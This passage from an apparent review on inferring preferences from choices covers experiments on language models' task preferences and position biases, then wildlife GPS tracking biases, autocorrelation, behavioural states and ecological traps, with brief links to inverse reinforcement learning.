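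Nearly every model most preferred a set of "leisure" questions, often by hundreds of points. To create these, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had another model invent questions that would prompt similar writing. People on Quora wrote the other 180 questions in that comparison. The preference for leisure questions could therefore partly be a preference for model-written questions, even though the model wrote them in the style of real ones at the researchers' direction.

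Another experiment let models choose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and three were creative, such as writing metaphors. Models usually chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones of the same output length, so they were not just avoiding long answers. The gap grew with the model's score on a general capability index. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering, and 0.58 among the nine that don't, which was not statistically significant.

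More capable models also had stronger and more consistent preferences. A model is inconsistent if it picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Such cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 for the Quora-style questions.

The paper uses "preference" only for a disposition to choose and takes no position on whether models have experiences. It also warns that an unlabelled feature of a task may be what attracts or repels a model, and that output word count is a crude measure of effort. A forced choice also cannot show whether the model would rather do neither task. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same choose-then-perform test but lets the model opt out, which gives the scale a zero point.

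### Position and menu effects

The order of the options strongly influenced many of the models in the Wang experiments. When choosing between work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first by 964 points, which means it would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks at odds of 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second of two questions by 284 points but the first of two work tasks by 196. Models that reason before answering had smaller biases on average.

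Showing each pair of options in both orders lets researchers separate a model's preference from the effect of position, if position shifts the log odds by a constant amount. Suppose a model picks a poem over a spreadsheet 90 percent of the time when the poem comes first and 60 percent when it comes second. The log odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Their average, 1.30, is the preference for the poem, and it means the model would choose the poem 79 percent of the time if position had no effect. Half their difference, 0.90, is the effect of position.

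Position bias can also look like inconsistency. If a model always takes the first option, and it compares three options in pairs with the order within each pair randomized, it will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. When Wang and colleagues excluded the most biased models, the correlation between capability and cycles was still −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for work tasks, too weak to distinguish from chance.

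Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the bias directly by asking 12 models to choose between two identical investments. An unbiased model would split its choices evenly, but nine of the 12 gave one label more than 95 percent of the probability on average. Once the researchers had corrected for position, the same models never favoured an investment with a lower return and a higher risk. Position alone decided none of the choices in which one investment was clearly better, 14 percent of those with a real trade-off, and 42 percent of near ties. An observer can therefore trust a model's large preferences much more than its small ones.

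The menu of options also affected the models' choices. Under the softmax rule, adding a third option should leave the odds between the first two unchanged, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added an investment worse than the other two and scored each model from 0 to 1 on how stable the odds remained. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.92, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 1.2, while Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.12, which corresponds to a factor of about 15. A reward inferred from pairs of options may therefore predict choices from longer menus poorly, even when the observer knows what was on each menu.

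They also trained a model to have a specific level of risk aversion, to test whether their method could recover it. The method estimated a risk aversion of 0.00456, against a target of 0.0045. Training also nearly eliminated the model's position bias, so the bias is not a fixed property of such models. But training and estimation used the same formula for preferences, and the model gave every answer as a single label without reasoning first.

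Some choices may be mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the softmax rule with lapses, in which the model picks at random from the menu. If a model lapses 10 percent of the time and the menu has two options, it will choose even an overwhelmingly preferred option only 95 percent of the time. An observer who ignored lapses would estimate the option's advantage as log 19, or about 2.9, however much larger it really was.

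### Weights inferred from a day's schedule

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, infer preferences from how people and models divide the 1,440 minutes of a day among work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities. They assume that each person maximises the sum of *w* log *h* over the four activities, where *h* is the time spent on an activity and *w* is its weight. An extra minute on an activity then adds about *w*/*h* to the sum. In the best schedule this gain is the same for every activity, because otherwise moving a minute from one activity to another would increase the sum. The time spent on each activity is therefore proportional to its weight.

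The method therefore assumes that shares of time equal shares of value, as Baum and Rachlin proposed for pigeons. The 4,307 Americans in the survey data averaged 578 minutes of sleep and personal care and 266 of leisure, so the formula gives sleep and personal care 2.2 times the weight of leisure. The weights would be the same whether people enjoyed sleeping or merely needed it, and the formula can't distinguish someone who likes work from someone whose employer sets the hours.

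Qi and colleagues mainly study how the weights vary with age, income, race and marital status, and whether language models reproduce the pattern. They gave five models each respondent's profile and asked for a schedule, then compared the weights inferred from those schedules with the human weights on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. Claude 3.7 scored 0.78 for work, while Qwen-2.5 scored below zero for all three activities reported. In the survey, living with a spouse lowered the weight on work by 0.236 relative to other activities, but in GPT-4o's schedules, living with a spouse raised that weight by 0.046.

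These coefficients call for some caution. Qi and colleagues report setting the weight of "other activities" to zero as a reference point, but their printed formula would then predict zero minutes of them, when people averaged 349. They also report that the weights stay fairly stable when the mix of people in the sample changes. A more demanding test would change the constraints, for example by comparing the same people on working days and holidays. Qi and colleagues note that the weights depend on the assumed formula and that anything it leaves out could bias them.

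The comparison is also about how well models imitate people, not what the models prefer. The prompt told each model to be an American with a given background, and the model only wrote down four numbers and never had to spend the time.

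## Tracking studies of wild animals, their biases and corrections

Researchers don't control the options a wild animal chooses among, and often the only record of its choices is a series of GPS positions. Some positions are missing, and many are nearly the same as the one before. The series may also mix several behaviours, or several animals with different preferences. Any of these problems can create an apparent preference or hide a real one. Ecologists have a partial correction for each.

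### Missing positions

Trees and steep terrain can stop a GPS collar from getting a position, or fix. Frair, Nielsen and colleagues (2004), in *Removing GPS collar bias in habitat selection studies*, measured the effect by leaving collars about a metre above the ground for a day at a time at 194 sites in the Rocky Mountains and foothills of Alberta. Televilt collars made in 1999 got 91.6 percent of attempted fixes on open ground but only 67.6 percent in closed conifer forest. Lotek collars from 2001 got 94.9 and 93.5 percent. Dense undergrowth can block far more fixes. In the New Zealand tests reported in *Lightweight GPS-Tags, One Giant Leap for Wildlife Tracking*, small tags got 89 percent of attempted fixes on average, but 37 percent in native forest with an understorey.

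With two habitats, missed fixes add log(*P*_forest/*P*_open) to the selection coefficient for forest, where *P* is the chance that the collar gets a fix. This error is log(0.676/0.916), or −0.30, for the Televilt collars and −0.01 for the Lotek collars. An animal whose true coefficient for closed forest is 0.2 would therefore seem to avoid the forest if it wore a Televilt collar and to select the forest if it wore a Lotek collar.

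Frair and colleagues also tested the effect on a real track. They chose a female elk whose Lotek collar had recorded 96 percent of its hourly fixes over five months, and deleted 10 to 40 percent of the fixes in the pattern they expected from a Televilt collar. The elk avoided closed conifer forest, with a coefficient of −0.54 relative to open ground, and the deletions made this avoidance look stronger than it was. No coefficient changed sign, but the true coefficients for the four forest types were all more than 0.5 away from zero, so a moderate bias could not easily reverse them.

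Missing fixes in one habitat can also distort the estimate of selection for another feature. This elk seems to have used areas near trails more when it was under dense conifers, so losing fixes there hid its selection for trails. When fixes were scheduled every six hours and 30 percent were missing, Frair and colleagues failed to detect that selection in seven out of ten trials.

More data narrowed the confidence intervals but did not centre them any better, so the bias grew relative to the stated uncertainty. When fixes were hourly and at least 20 percent were missing, every estimate for closed conifer forest differed significantly from the original one.

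#### Weighting by the chance of a fix

The simplest correction gives each recorded fix a weight of 1/*P*. If a deer's collar misses half of its fixes under trees and none in the open, 400 attempts in meadow and 200 in woodland produce 400 meadow fixes and 100 woodland fixes. Woodland's share then appears to be 20 percent, when the deer was there for 33 percent of the attempts. Giving each woodland fix a weight of 1/0.5, or 2, raises the woodland count to 200 and corrects the share to 33 percent. In a valley that is 20 percent woodland, this raises the coefficient for woodland from 0 to 0.69.

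The answer is only as accurate as the estimate of *P*. If the analyst believed that 70 percent of the collar's attempted fixes under trees succeeded, the weighted woodland count would be 143 and the share 26 percent.

In a second method, the analyst replaces each missing fix with a random point near the fixes before and after it, favouring places where the collar tends to fail. The analyst then repeats the analysis with new random points and averages the results. Frair and colleagues compared both methods on the elk's six-hourly fixes with 30 percent missing. The table gives the share of trials in which the analysis missed a real effect.

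| Real effect | No correction | Weighting | Filling gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for deciduous forest | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Selection for mixed forest | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Selection for areas near trails | 70% | 40% | 60% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the pattern makes sense. Weighting makes some fixes count more but adds no new ones, so it doesn't restore the lost sample size, and that loss matters most in a rare habitat such as deciduous forest. Filling gaps does restore the sample size, but it places the new points without regard to trails, which makes the elk's attraction to trails look weaker than it is.

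The comparison makes both methods look better than they would in practice, because Frair and colleagues used the same model of collar failure to delete the fixes and to correct for the deletions. In practice nobody knows the failure rates that well. Their model predicted success rates between 63 and 98 percent, but one Televilt collar in closed conifer forest had a success rate of only 12.8 percent. A test collar also stays upright and still, unlike one on an animal. *Are all global positioning system collars created equal* reports slight differences between the fix rates of test collars and those of collars on wolves and elk, which suggests that behaviour or movement also affects reception. Weights based on habitat do not correct that part of the bias.

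Missing fixes cause additional problems for step-selection functions. A step with a turning angle needs three consecutive fixes, so if a collar misses 30 percent of fixes at random, only 34 percent (0.7³) of the possible steps are usable. Weighting individual fixes doesn't work in the conditional regression these models usually use. *Methods for implementing integrated step-selection functions with incomplete data* (Hofmann, Cozzi and Fieberg, 2024) describes alternatives.

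A driving log has the same bias if the recorder fails more often in tunnels, and the same weighting can correct it. Researchers similarly weight platform data by the chance that a user saw an item.

### Positions that repeat one another

A deer that is in a wood at noon will probably still be there five minutes later, so a second location fix at that time adds little information. Ecologists call this dependence between successive fixes autocorrelation. An ordinary logistic regression ignores it and treats each fix as independent evidence.

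Correlation between an animal's successive location fixes can greatly reduce the information they provide. Suppose the correlation between one fix and the next is 0.9 and falls by the same factor with each further interval. Then *n* fixes are worth about *n* × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9) independent ones when estimating an average, so 2,000 fixes are worth about 105. In a study of plains bison, Craiu and colleagues simulated tracks and found that the usual variance estimates were about ten times too small (reviewed in Fieberg, Matthiopoulos and colleagues, 2010, *Correlation and studies of habitat selection*).

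If the variance is underestimated tenfold, confidence intervals should be 3.2 times as wide. For the animal with 36 fixes in meadow and 14 in forest, in a landscape that is half meadow, the coefficient of 0.94 had a standard error of 0.31. If that variance were ten times too small, the 95 percent interval would run from about −1.0 to 2.9. This includes zero, so the fixes would no longer show that the animal selected meadow.

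#### Thinning, grouping and weighting

The oldest remedy is thinning, which can discard most of the data. Fieberg and colleagues cite a study of Columbian black-tailed deer in which McNay and Bunnell deleted about 90 percent of the recorded locations to make the rest independent. Thinning also loses the detailed movement data that make GPS collars worth their cost and, as with the simulated seabirds, it doesn't correct an estimate that was already wrong.

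Another approach keeps the estimate and corrects only the standard error. The analyst groups the fixes into roughly independent blocks and measures uncertainty from how much the blocks differ. In the Yellowstone elk study, steps by the same animal showed little correlation once they were more than 14 steps, or 70 hours, apart. Fortin and colleagues discarded stretches of 15 steps to separate their blocks. Forester and colleagues later avoided that loss by splitting the steps into two sets of blocks, calculating standard errors from each set and averaging them. Fieberg and colleagues considered such corrections a pragmatic choice until more elaborate models became easier to use with large data sets.

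In *Mitigating pseudoreplication and bias in resource selection functions with autocorrelation-informed weighting*, Alston, Fleming and colleagues (2023) treat autocorrelation as a source of biased estimates as well as overconfident ones. They keep every fix but give less weight to those that mostly repeat the fixes recorded around the same time. This widens the confidence intervals, and it can also change the estimate if the fixes are unevenly spaced in time. Suppose a collar records a deer's location every hour during a week in meadow, then once a day, to save its battery, during a week in woodland. Of the 175 fixes, 168, or 96 percent, are in meadow, although the deer divided its time equally. If the hourly fixes get less weight because they largely repeat one another, the estimate moves back towards 50 percent.

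Gerber and colleagues describe thinning and weighting as options for a broad analysis of a home range, but note that thinning has drawbacks. Neither method corrects for places the animal could not have reached between fixes. A step-selection function does, and it also removes part of the dependence between fixes, but its steps can still be correlated, for example when an animal feeds in one area for hours.

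Consecutive time steps in a demonstration are also correlated, so a thousand frames from one drive give less information about a driver's reward function than one frame from each of a thousand drives.

### Selection that changes with availability

Even a complete track with accurate confidence intervals describes selection under only one set of conditions. An animal's selection of a habitat can change with the habitat's availability, which ecologists call a functional response. Mysterud and Ims drew attention to functional responses in 1998, and Beyer and colleagues argue that ecologists should expect them.

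Fieberg and colleagues describe two field examples. Godvik and colleagues found that red deer selected pasture less strongly where there was more of it. One would expect this if pasture offers food but little cover, since a deer with plenty of pasture can eat its fill and still spend much of the day in the forest. Hebblewhite and Merrill found that wolves avoided centres of human activity more strongly when their home ranges contained more human activity.

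Ecologists usually find such patterns by estimating a coefficient for each animal and plotting it against what was available in that animal's home range. The plot compares different animals in different places, so something other than availability may cause the pattern. Wolves that live near people may have had worse experiences with them. Population density could also differ, and Gerber and colleagues point out that crowding generally weakens selection.

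#### Coefficients that depend on availability

*Generalized functional responses for species distributions* (Matthiopoulos, Hebblewhite and colleagues, 2011) models each selection coefficient as a function of availability, estimated from animals in different surroundings. The model can then predict a different coefficient for a new landscape.

The animal that needs one hour a day at the waterside shows how this works. Let *r* be the waterside's share of the land. The animal's time is split 1 to 23, so its coefficient for waterside is

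*b* = log(1/23) + log[(1 − *r*)/*r*]

| Waterside share of land | Coefficient for waterside |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.46 |
| 10% | −0.94 |
| 50% | −3.14 |

Suppose an analyst uses data from the first two landscapes to predict use in the third. The coefficient from the first landscape predicts that the animal will spend 81 percent of its time at the waterside, and the coefficient from the second predicts 28 percent. If the analyst instead makes the coefficient a straight-line function of log[(1 − *r*)/*r*], two landscapes are enough to determine the line, and the prediction is 4 percent, which is exactly right.

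But the analyst doesn't know the correct function in advance. A straight line in *r* itself fits the first two landscapes just as well. Extending that line to the third gives a coefficient of −11.6 and a prediction that the animal will visit the waterside for less than a second a day. Letting coefficients vary can therefore produce worse predictions than fixing them if the new landscape lies far outside the range of the old ones.

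#### Testing predictions in new places

This makes it important to test a model on places or animals that the analyst didn't use to fit it. Holding back random fixes from the same track is a weak test, because the model is still fitted to the fixes on either side of each one, which nearly reveal its location. *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations* recommends leaving out one whole animal at a time. Leaving out a whole region better tests whether the model transfers elsewhere, since a new animal in the same valley faces similar options.

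Matthiopoulos and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on data from tracked wolves, and reported that it predicted considerably better than existing models with random effects. This supports modelling the functional response where availability varies enough to estimate it, but doesn't guarantee that a particular model will work in a landscape unlike any in the data. Gerber and colleagues advise great caution with any prediction outside the original study area, and recommend first checking that the sampled area is representative of the new one.

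Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem when the environment changes, because reward weights that fit behaviour where an option was rare may mispredict behaviour where that option is common.

### Several behaviours in one track

Suppose a deer's range is half meadow and half woodland. The deer feeds for 12 hours a day, spending 90 percent of that time in meadow, and rests for the other 12, spending 90 percent of that time in woodland. Analysing all its location fixes together gives a coefficient of 0 for meadow, which suggests indifference. Analysing them separately by activity gives 2.2 for feeding and −2.2 for resting.

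Travel is also a difficulty because an animal can cover a lot of ground in little time. Serrouya (2017) compared fixes from 25 collared caribou with 63 trails that researchers followed in the snow in the same area between 2001 and 2009. The two methods gave similar results for most habitat features, including selection for old forest with food, but differed on forestry roads. The trails followed roads 42 percent more than the roads' availability would predict, but the GPS fixes did not show this selection.

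An animal's trail measures habitat use by distance, while location fixes taken at regular intervals measure it by time. If a caribou walks along a road for one hour at 4 kilometres an hour and then feeds in the forest for eight hours at half a kilometre an hour, half of its trail is on the road but only 11 percent of its fixes are. Both figures are correct, but the distance figure is probably more useful for assessing the risk of caribou meeting wolves or vehicles on roads, and the time figure for finding feeding grounds. The collars also recorded positions only every two to six hours, so they could easily miss a short trip along a road.

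#### Inferring behaviour from movement

Ecologists can sometimes separate behaviours with a simple rule, such as treating a bird's night positions as roosting. Otherwise they often use a hidden Markov model, in which the animal is always in one of a few unobserved states, such as resting, searching or travelling. Each state has its own typical step lengths and turning angles, and its own probabilities of switching to the other states.

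Suppose an animal's steps average 100 metres in a slow state and 1,000 metres in a fast one, step lengths follow an exponential distribution in each state, and the animal stays in the same state from one step to the next 90 percent of the time. A 300-metre step is ambiguous by itself, because its probability density is 0.00050 in the slow state and 0.00074 in the fast one. If the previous step was known to be slow, the probability that this one is also slow is 86 percent, from odds of 0.9 × 0.00050 to 0.1 × 0.00074. If the previous step was known to be fast, that probability falls to 7 percent. A full analysis also uses the later steps.

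After inferring an animal's behavioural states, the analyst can estimate selection separately for each one. This is the easiest method, as Gerber and colleagues explain, but it treats the inferred states as certain. Newer models estimate states and selection together, so uncertainty about the states carries over into the selection coefficients.

Both methods find patterns of movement, which the analyst then labels as behaviors. A slow animal might be feeding, resting or struggling through deep snow. *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations* describes a study in which Buderman and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to detect meetings between male and female white-tailed deer, then checked the results and found that the model had identified the meetings wrongly. Direct observation or an accelerometer on the collar can show whether the labels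 are right, but many studies have neither.

#### One ringed seal, several answers

The ringed seal from the same paper illustrates how much the choice of model matters. A transmitter tracked the seal in Hudson Bay from late October 2012 to mid-March 2013, and the researchers reduced the track to 140 daily positions. They then examined how the seal's movements related to the diversity of its prey.

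| Model | Relationship with prey diversity |
|---|---|
| Resource selection function, all 140 positions | Positive and statistically significant |
| Resource selection function, every tenth position | Positive and of similar size, but not significant |
| Step-selection functions | Much weaker and not significant |
| Hidden Markov model, slow state | More likely where prey was more diverse |
| Hidden Markov model, medium-speed state | Less likely where prey was more diverse |
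| Hidden Markov model, fast state | Little change |

The maps from these models differed as much as the coefficients. The maps from the resource selection functions and the slow state both highlighted a small area with diverse prey. The step-selection maps were much more even, and the map for the medium-speed state was nearly the reverse of the first two. Someone deciding which waters to protect could reach different decisions from the same track, depending on the model.

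*An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations* attributes the significant result to autocorrelation because the significance disappeared after thinning. Autocorrelation did make the evidence look stronger than it was, but this doesn't show that prey diversity is unimportant to the seal. The thinned track had only 14 positions, too few to detect anything but a very strong effect, and the estimate hardly changed. The weaker step-selection result is also less contradictory than it looks, because weak selection at each step can add up to a strong pattern over months, as the square law shows.

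The hidden Markov model describes what the seal was doing in the places it visited, without comparing them with places it could have visited. The slow state agrees with the resource selection function partly because an animal that moves slowly stays in an area longer, so more of its recorded positions fall there. If slow movement means feeding, this supports the idea that the seal fed in areas of diverse prey, but the track can't confirm that slow movement means feeding. The analysis covered one seal and one habitat feature, used coarse prey data, and was meant to compare methods, not to determine what ringed seals need.

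Similarly, when one recording shows a person pursuing several goals, such as a courier delivering parcels and then looking for lunch, there may be no single reward function that explains it well.

### Animals that differ

Averaging over animals can mislead as badly as averaging over behaviours. Suppose ten deer live in country that is half meadow. Five have a coefficient of 1 for meadow and spend 73 percent of their time there, and the other five have a coefficient of −1 and spend 27 percent. Pooling the fixes from all ten gives a coefficient of 0 and predicts 50 percent, which is wrong by 23 percentage points for every deer.

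Pooling also makes the result look too certain. Ten deer with 1,000 fixes each are a sample of ten, but a pooled regression treats the fixes as 10,000 independent observations.

Alternatively, the analyst can fit a separate model to each animal and average the coefficients. This makes few assumptions, and Fieberg and colleagues point out that it also exposes gaps in the data. If only one animal had access to marsh, the analyst will see that every estimate for marsh comes from that animal. But the method needs enough fixes from each animal to fit a model, and dropping animals with short records may leave an unrepresentative group.

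The other main option is a model with random slopes, in which each animal has its own coefficient, drawn from a shared distribution that is usually normal. Estimates based on little data then move towards the group average. Suppose the group's average coefficient is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between animals, and two animals have raw estimates of 1.5. If the standard errors are 0.2 for the first animal and 1.0 for the second, the first estimate moves only to 1.3 and the second moves to about 0.5, because an estimate that noisy could easily be extreme by chance.

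This works well when most animals are near the average, but in the example of the ten deer, it would pull the estimate for a deer with a short record towards 0, a coefficient that none of the ten has. The analyst should therefore look at the individual estimates before relying on the average, and consider whether the animals fall into groups, such as males and females.

Gerber and colleagues recommend random slopes as standard practice. They cite a review by Muff and colleagues, which found that most habitat studies with random effects let only the intercept vary between animals. Varying only the intercept does little to solve the problem, because the slopes measure selection, and giving every animal the same slopes still pools the animals.

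A model of one animal's habitat selection may need less data than ecologists often assume. Gerber and colleagues cite calculations by Street and colleagues which suggest that about 100 recorded locations per animal can be enough to detect moderate or strong selection for one behaviour in one season. When the average effect is strong, fewer than ten animals may be enough to detect it in the population, but a study needs more animals when they differ more from one another.

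Fronville, Pichler and colleagues (2026) replace the usual step-selection formula with a neural network in *Analyzing animal movement using deep learning*. The network can learn individual differences, as well as curved responses and interactions that the analyst did not specify. In simulations with simple linear effects, it recovered the same effect sizes as the conventional model. In wild boar from urban and rural areas, it found differences in movement that corresponded to where the animals lived. Fronville and colleagues consider these differences biologically plausible, but a boar's location could cause its behaviour as easily as result from its preferences, so the differences may not persist if a rural boar moves to the city.

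A reward function fitted to the pooled logs of many users can likewise describe an average user who doesn't exist.

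## Field studies that compare occupancy with survival and breeding

Even a selection coefficient free of tracking errors doesn't show whether an animal does well in the places it selects. Researchers who infer value, or fitness, from occupancy must first infer preference from occupancy, then value from preference. The first inference can fail because of barriers, rivals or missing location fixes. The second can fail even if an experimenter has measured the preference perfectly. To check the second inference, researchers need a measure of value that doesn't come from the animals' locations, such as how many survive or how many young they raise.

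Many studies don't compare occupancy with survival or breeding. *Early breeders choose differently*, a study of nesting woodpeckers, points out that use-availability studies of nest sites usually assume that heavy use relative to availability indicates both preference and good habitat.

### Why crowded habitat can be poor habitat

Van Horne (1983), in *Density as a misleading indicator of habitat quality*, challenged the common practice of judging a habitat by how many animals live there. Dominant animals can force others to crowd into poor habitat. Suppose 20 adults occupy a wood and drive 60 younger animals into an equal area of scrub. The adults raise two young each, while the younger animals raise an average of 0.2. The scrub holds three times as many animals as the wood but produces only 12 young, compared with 40 in the wood.

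The season of the count matters too. Deer might spread across high pasture in summer but depend for survival on a small sheltered valley that they use only in deep snow. A summer count would record no deer there. Numbers can also lag behind changes in habitat quality, so that animals remain plentiful for a while after a habitat deteriorates, or scarce for a while after it improves.

David Garshelis extended the criticism to selection in a 2000 book chapter, *Delusions in Habitat Evaluation*. A habitat's importance depends on what it contributes to survival and reproduction, which selection may not reflect. For example, an animal that needs the waterside may spend only one hour a day there. Garshelis favoured comparing the survival and reproduction of animals that live among different mixtures of habitat, which takes much longer than comparing their locations with random points.

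### Whether birds breed best where they are densest

Bock and Jones (2004), in *Avian Habitat Evaluation*, tested how often bird density is a poor guide to breeding success. They gathered 109 published comparisons of breeding at sites with different densities, covering 67 bird species in North America and Europe. The denser sites produced more young per bird in 72 percent of the comparisons and more young per hectare in 85 percent.

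The figure per hectare is higher because it also counts the extra birds. If ten pairs raise two young each on one site and four pairs raise three each on another of the same size, the first site produces 20 young and the second 12. A conservation group might prefer to buy the first site, even though a bird would breed more successfully at the second. In about 13 percent of cases, greater numbers made up for poorer success per bird. In the remaining 15 percent, the denser site wasn't ahead on either measure.

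Density usually identifies the better place for an individual bird, but it fails to in more than a quarter of cases. Bock and Jones found that these failures were similarly common across kinds of bird and habitat, but more common where people had disturbed the landscape. This suggests that birds can misjudge places unlike those in which they evolved.

The 72 percent figure is also evidence against a perfectly ideal free distribution, in which success per bird would be the same at every site. Something, perhaps territorial neighbours, seems to keep some birds out of the better sites.

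In *Is Density an Indicator of Breeding Success?*, Vickery, Hunter and Wells (1992) tested Van Horne's argument on three species of sparrow and found no clear link between high density and high breeding success in any of them. Grasshopper sparrows did best on plots of medium density and poorly where territories were sparse. A comparison of two plots could therefore make density look like a good or bad guide to breeding success, depending on which two the researcher picked.

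*The adaptive value of habitat preferences from a multi-scale spatial perspective*, a paper on marsh-nesting birds, cites a review in which habitat preferences affected breeding success in only 44 percent of studies. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Bock and Jones's 72 percent, which concerns density rather than preferences. A study may also find no effect because it included too few nests, or because nearly every bird had chosen a good place. Pérot and Villard (2009), in *Putting density back into the habitat-quality equation*, argue that density may still reflect quality in most systems, since nobody knows how common the exceptions are.

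### Ecological traps

The most serious exception is an ecological trap, in which an animal prefers a habitat where it does worse than it would in other available habitats. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, call this a severe trap. They also describe an equal-preference trap, in which the animal can't tell the worse habitat from the better one and settles in either.

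Mayflies find water by looking for horizontally polarised light. Kriska and colleagues showed in field experiments that some asphalt roads polarise light horizontally more uniformly than a pond or stream does. Mayflies lay their eggs on these roads, and all the eggs die.

An observer who applied inverse reinforcement learning to the mayflies' flights would probably infer a reward for polarised light. That reward would correctly describe what guides the mayflies and predict their behaviour near a new road, but it would be a badly wrong description of what is good for them.

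#### How a cue goes out of date

Animals often have to choose a home before they can observe what will matter there. A bird that arrives in April can't count the caterpillars that will be there in June, so it may rely on a cue, such as how green the vegetation is. As long as the cue predicts food, natural selection favours birds that respond to it. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, describe animals that keep responding to a cue after people have suddenly changed the environment and the cue no longer predicts a good outcome.

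Robertson and Hutto distinguish three ways this can happen. The habitat can become less suitable while the cue stays the same, as when foresters spray a wood against insects but leave it just as green. The cue can become stronger while the habitat gets no better, as roughly happens with mayflies and asphalt. Or both can happen at once. Indigo buntings, for example, are attracted to forest edges, which natural disturbance used to create. When Weldon and Haddad cut experimental clearings with extra edge, older males favoured them, but birds there raised fewer young, presumably because the edges also attracted nest predators.

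Animals can settle in a place because others are already there. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* describes young reef fish that settle on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species are there. Where the young fish live therefore partly reflects where adults had already settled. *Potential misuse of avian density as a conservation metric* (2011) makes a similar point about birds that settle near one another, whose density is therefore a weaker sign of good habitat.

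### What it takes to demonstrate a trap

High density and poor breeding are not enough to show that a habitat is a trap. The scrub with 60 young animals has both, but those animals would rather be in the wood. Robertson and Hutto therefore require evidence that individuals prefer the habitat to the alternative, or like both equally, and that their fitness is lower there.

They suggest five ways to measure preference:

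- which habitat migrants settle first
- where the dominant animals live
- where animals return year after year
- which habitat keeps steady numbers while others fill and empty
- which habitat animals choose in an experiment

All the evidence of preference except the experiments has other possible explanations, so Robertson and Hutto recommend using several kinds together. They do not accept density or nonrandom use as evidence of preference.

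They then examined 45 papers that claimed to have found a trap or that others had cited as evidence of one.

| Evidence in the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| A reasonable measure of preference | 8 |
| Preference inferred from density | 18 |
| Preference inferred from a use-availability model | 6 |
| Estimates of both survival and breeding | 1 |
| All three criteria met | 5 |

Of the five studies, only those of mayflies on asphalt, dragonflies on oil slicks and buntings at forest edges had replicated plots, which Robertson and Hutto counted as strong evidence.

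More than half of the 45 papers relied on occupancy to establish preference, an inference that is least reliable when dominant animals may be displacing others. This doesn't show that ecological traps are rare, because many of the studies had other aims and few researchers can measure preference and fitness at the same time on several plots.

#### Shrikes in felled spruce plantations

In *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* (2011), Hollander, Van Dyck and colleagues studied the red-backed shrike, an insect-eating bird that winters in southern Africa and breeds on European farmland. In southern Belgium, it has also moved into large clearings where foresters have felled spruce plantations. The researchers monitored 118 potential breeding sites in the two habitats for three years, recording when males arrived and how well their nests did.

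| Measure | Clearings compared with farmland |
|---|---|
| Arrival of males | 3.6 days earlier |
| Wing length of males, a sign of age and possibly dominance | 1.5 mm longer |
| Success of first nests | Lower, by about 14% |
| Success of replacement nests | Lower, by about 1% |
| Young per successful nest | About half a nestling fewer |
| Body condition of nestlings | Poorer |

Early males could choose either habitat and tended to take the clearings. The difference in first nests matters even though a pair that loses its first nest can try again, because replacement broods averaged almost one nestling fewer. Farmland nestlings were also in better condition, so the farmland birds weren't raising more young of lower quality.

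Hollander and colleagues suggest that the clearings resemble the gaps that storms and fires once opened in natural forest, where shrikes probably lived before there were farms. The modern clearings may have more predators along their edges, and the shrikes nest there in young trees rather than in the thorny shrubs they use on farmland. The study didn't test these explanations or identify the cue the birds use.

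The evidence for preference is good but imperfect. Older males have longer wings and tend to arrive earlier, so the two measures are not fully independent. Some early males may also have been returning to a familiar site. The researchers excluded eight ringed males for this reason but could not recognise returning males without rings.

The study's larger gap is that it did not measure survival. Longer adult lives in the clearings could offset the poorer breeding there. Hollander and colleagues cite work on northern wheatears in Sweden, where differences in population growth between habitats came mostly from survival. They think it unlikely that better survival of the young compensated for the poorer breeding, because nestlings in poor condition usually survive less well.

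#### Why preference matters to the population

A sink is a habitat where deaths outnumber births. Animals may live in a sink only because better places are full, whereas they enter a trap by choice. Battin (2004), in *When good animals love bad habitats*, warns that population models that ignore this difference can be too optimistic.

Suppose a good habitat and a bad one each have room for 60 animals. Numbers grow by 10 percent a year in the good habitat and shrink by 20 percent in the bad one, and every year the animals fill their preferred habitat first.

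| Animals this year | Next year, if they prefer the good habitat | Next year, if they prefer the bad habitat |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 114 | 114 |
| 100 | 98 | 92 |
| 50 | 55 | 40 |

With 120 animals, both habitats are full, so researchers can't tell from a single count which one the animals prefer. As numbers fall, the less preferred habitat empties first, so counts from several years could reveal the preference. The population settles at 90 if the animals prefer the good habitat and dies out if they prefer the bad one.

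Evidence for such declines in the wild is limited. *Ecological traps*, a later review, finds that most research has examined behaviour in a few neighbouring patches rather than effects on whole populations.

### Selection and lifetime reproduction

Ecological traps show that animals can prefer habitats where they survive or breed less well. Researchers have also studied how closely preference matches habitat quality in ordinary conditions, by testing whether individuals that select a habitat more strongly leave more offspring.

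McLoughlin, Gaillard and colleagues (2007), in *Lifetime Reproductive Success and Composition of the Home Range*, made this comparison for 77 female roe deer in an enclosed French forest reserve. Researchers had followed the deer from birth to death between 1976 and 2000. Managers moved unmarked deer out every winter to keep the population well below what the reserve could support, so competition should have had little effect.

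For each deer, McLoughlin and colleagues calculated a selection ratio for each of five habitats, comparing the home range with the whole reserve, then scaled the ratios to add up to 1. A deer that showed no selection would score 0.2 for every habitat.

| Habitat | Share of reserve | Average share of home range | Average selection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature closed forest | 50.3% | 49.1% | 0.20 |
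| Young forest | 18.3% | 18.4% | 0.18 |
| Thicket | 16.4% | 18.4% | 0.19 |
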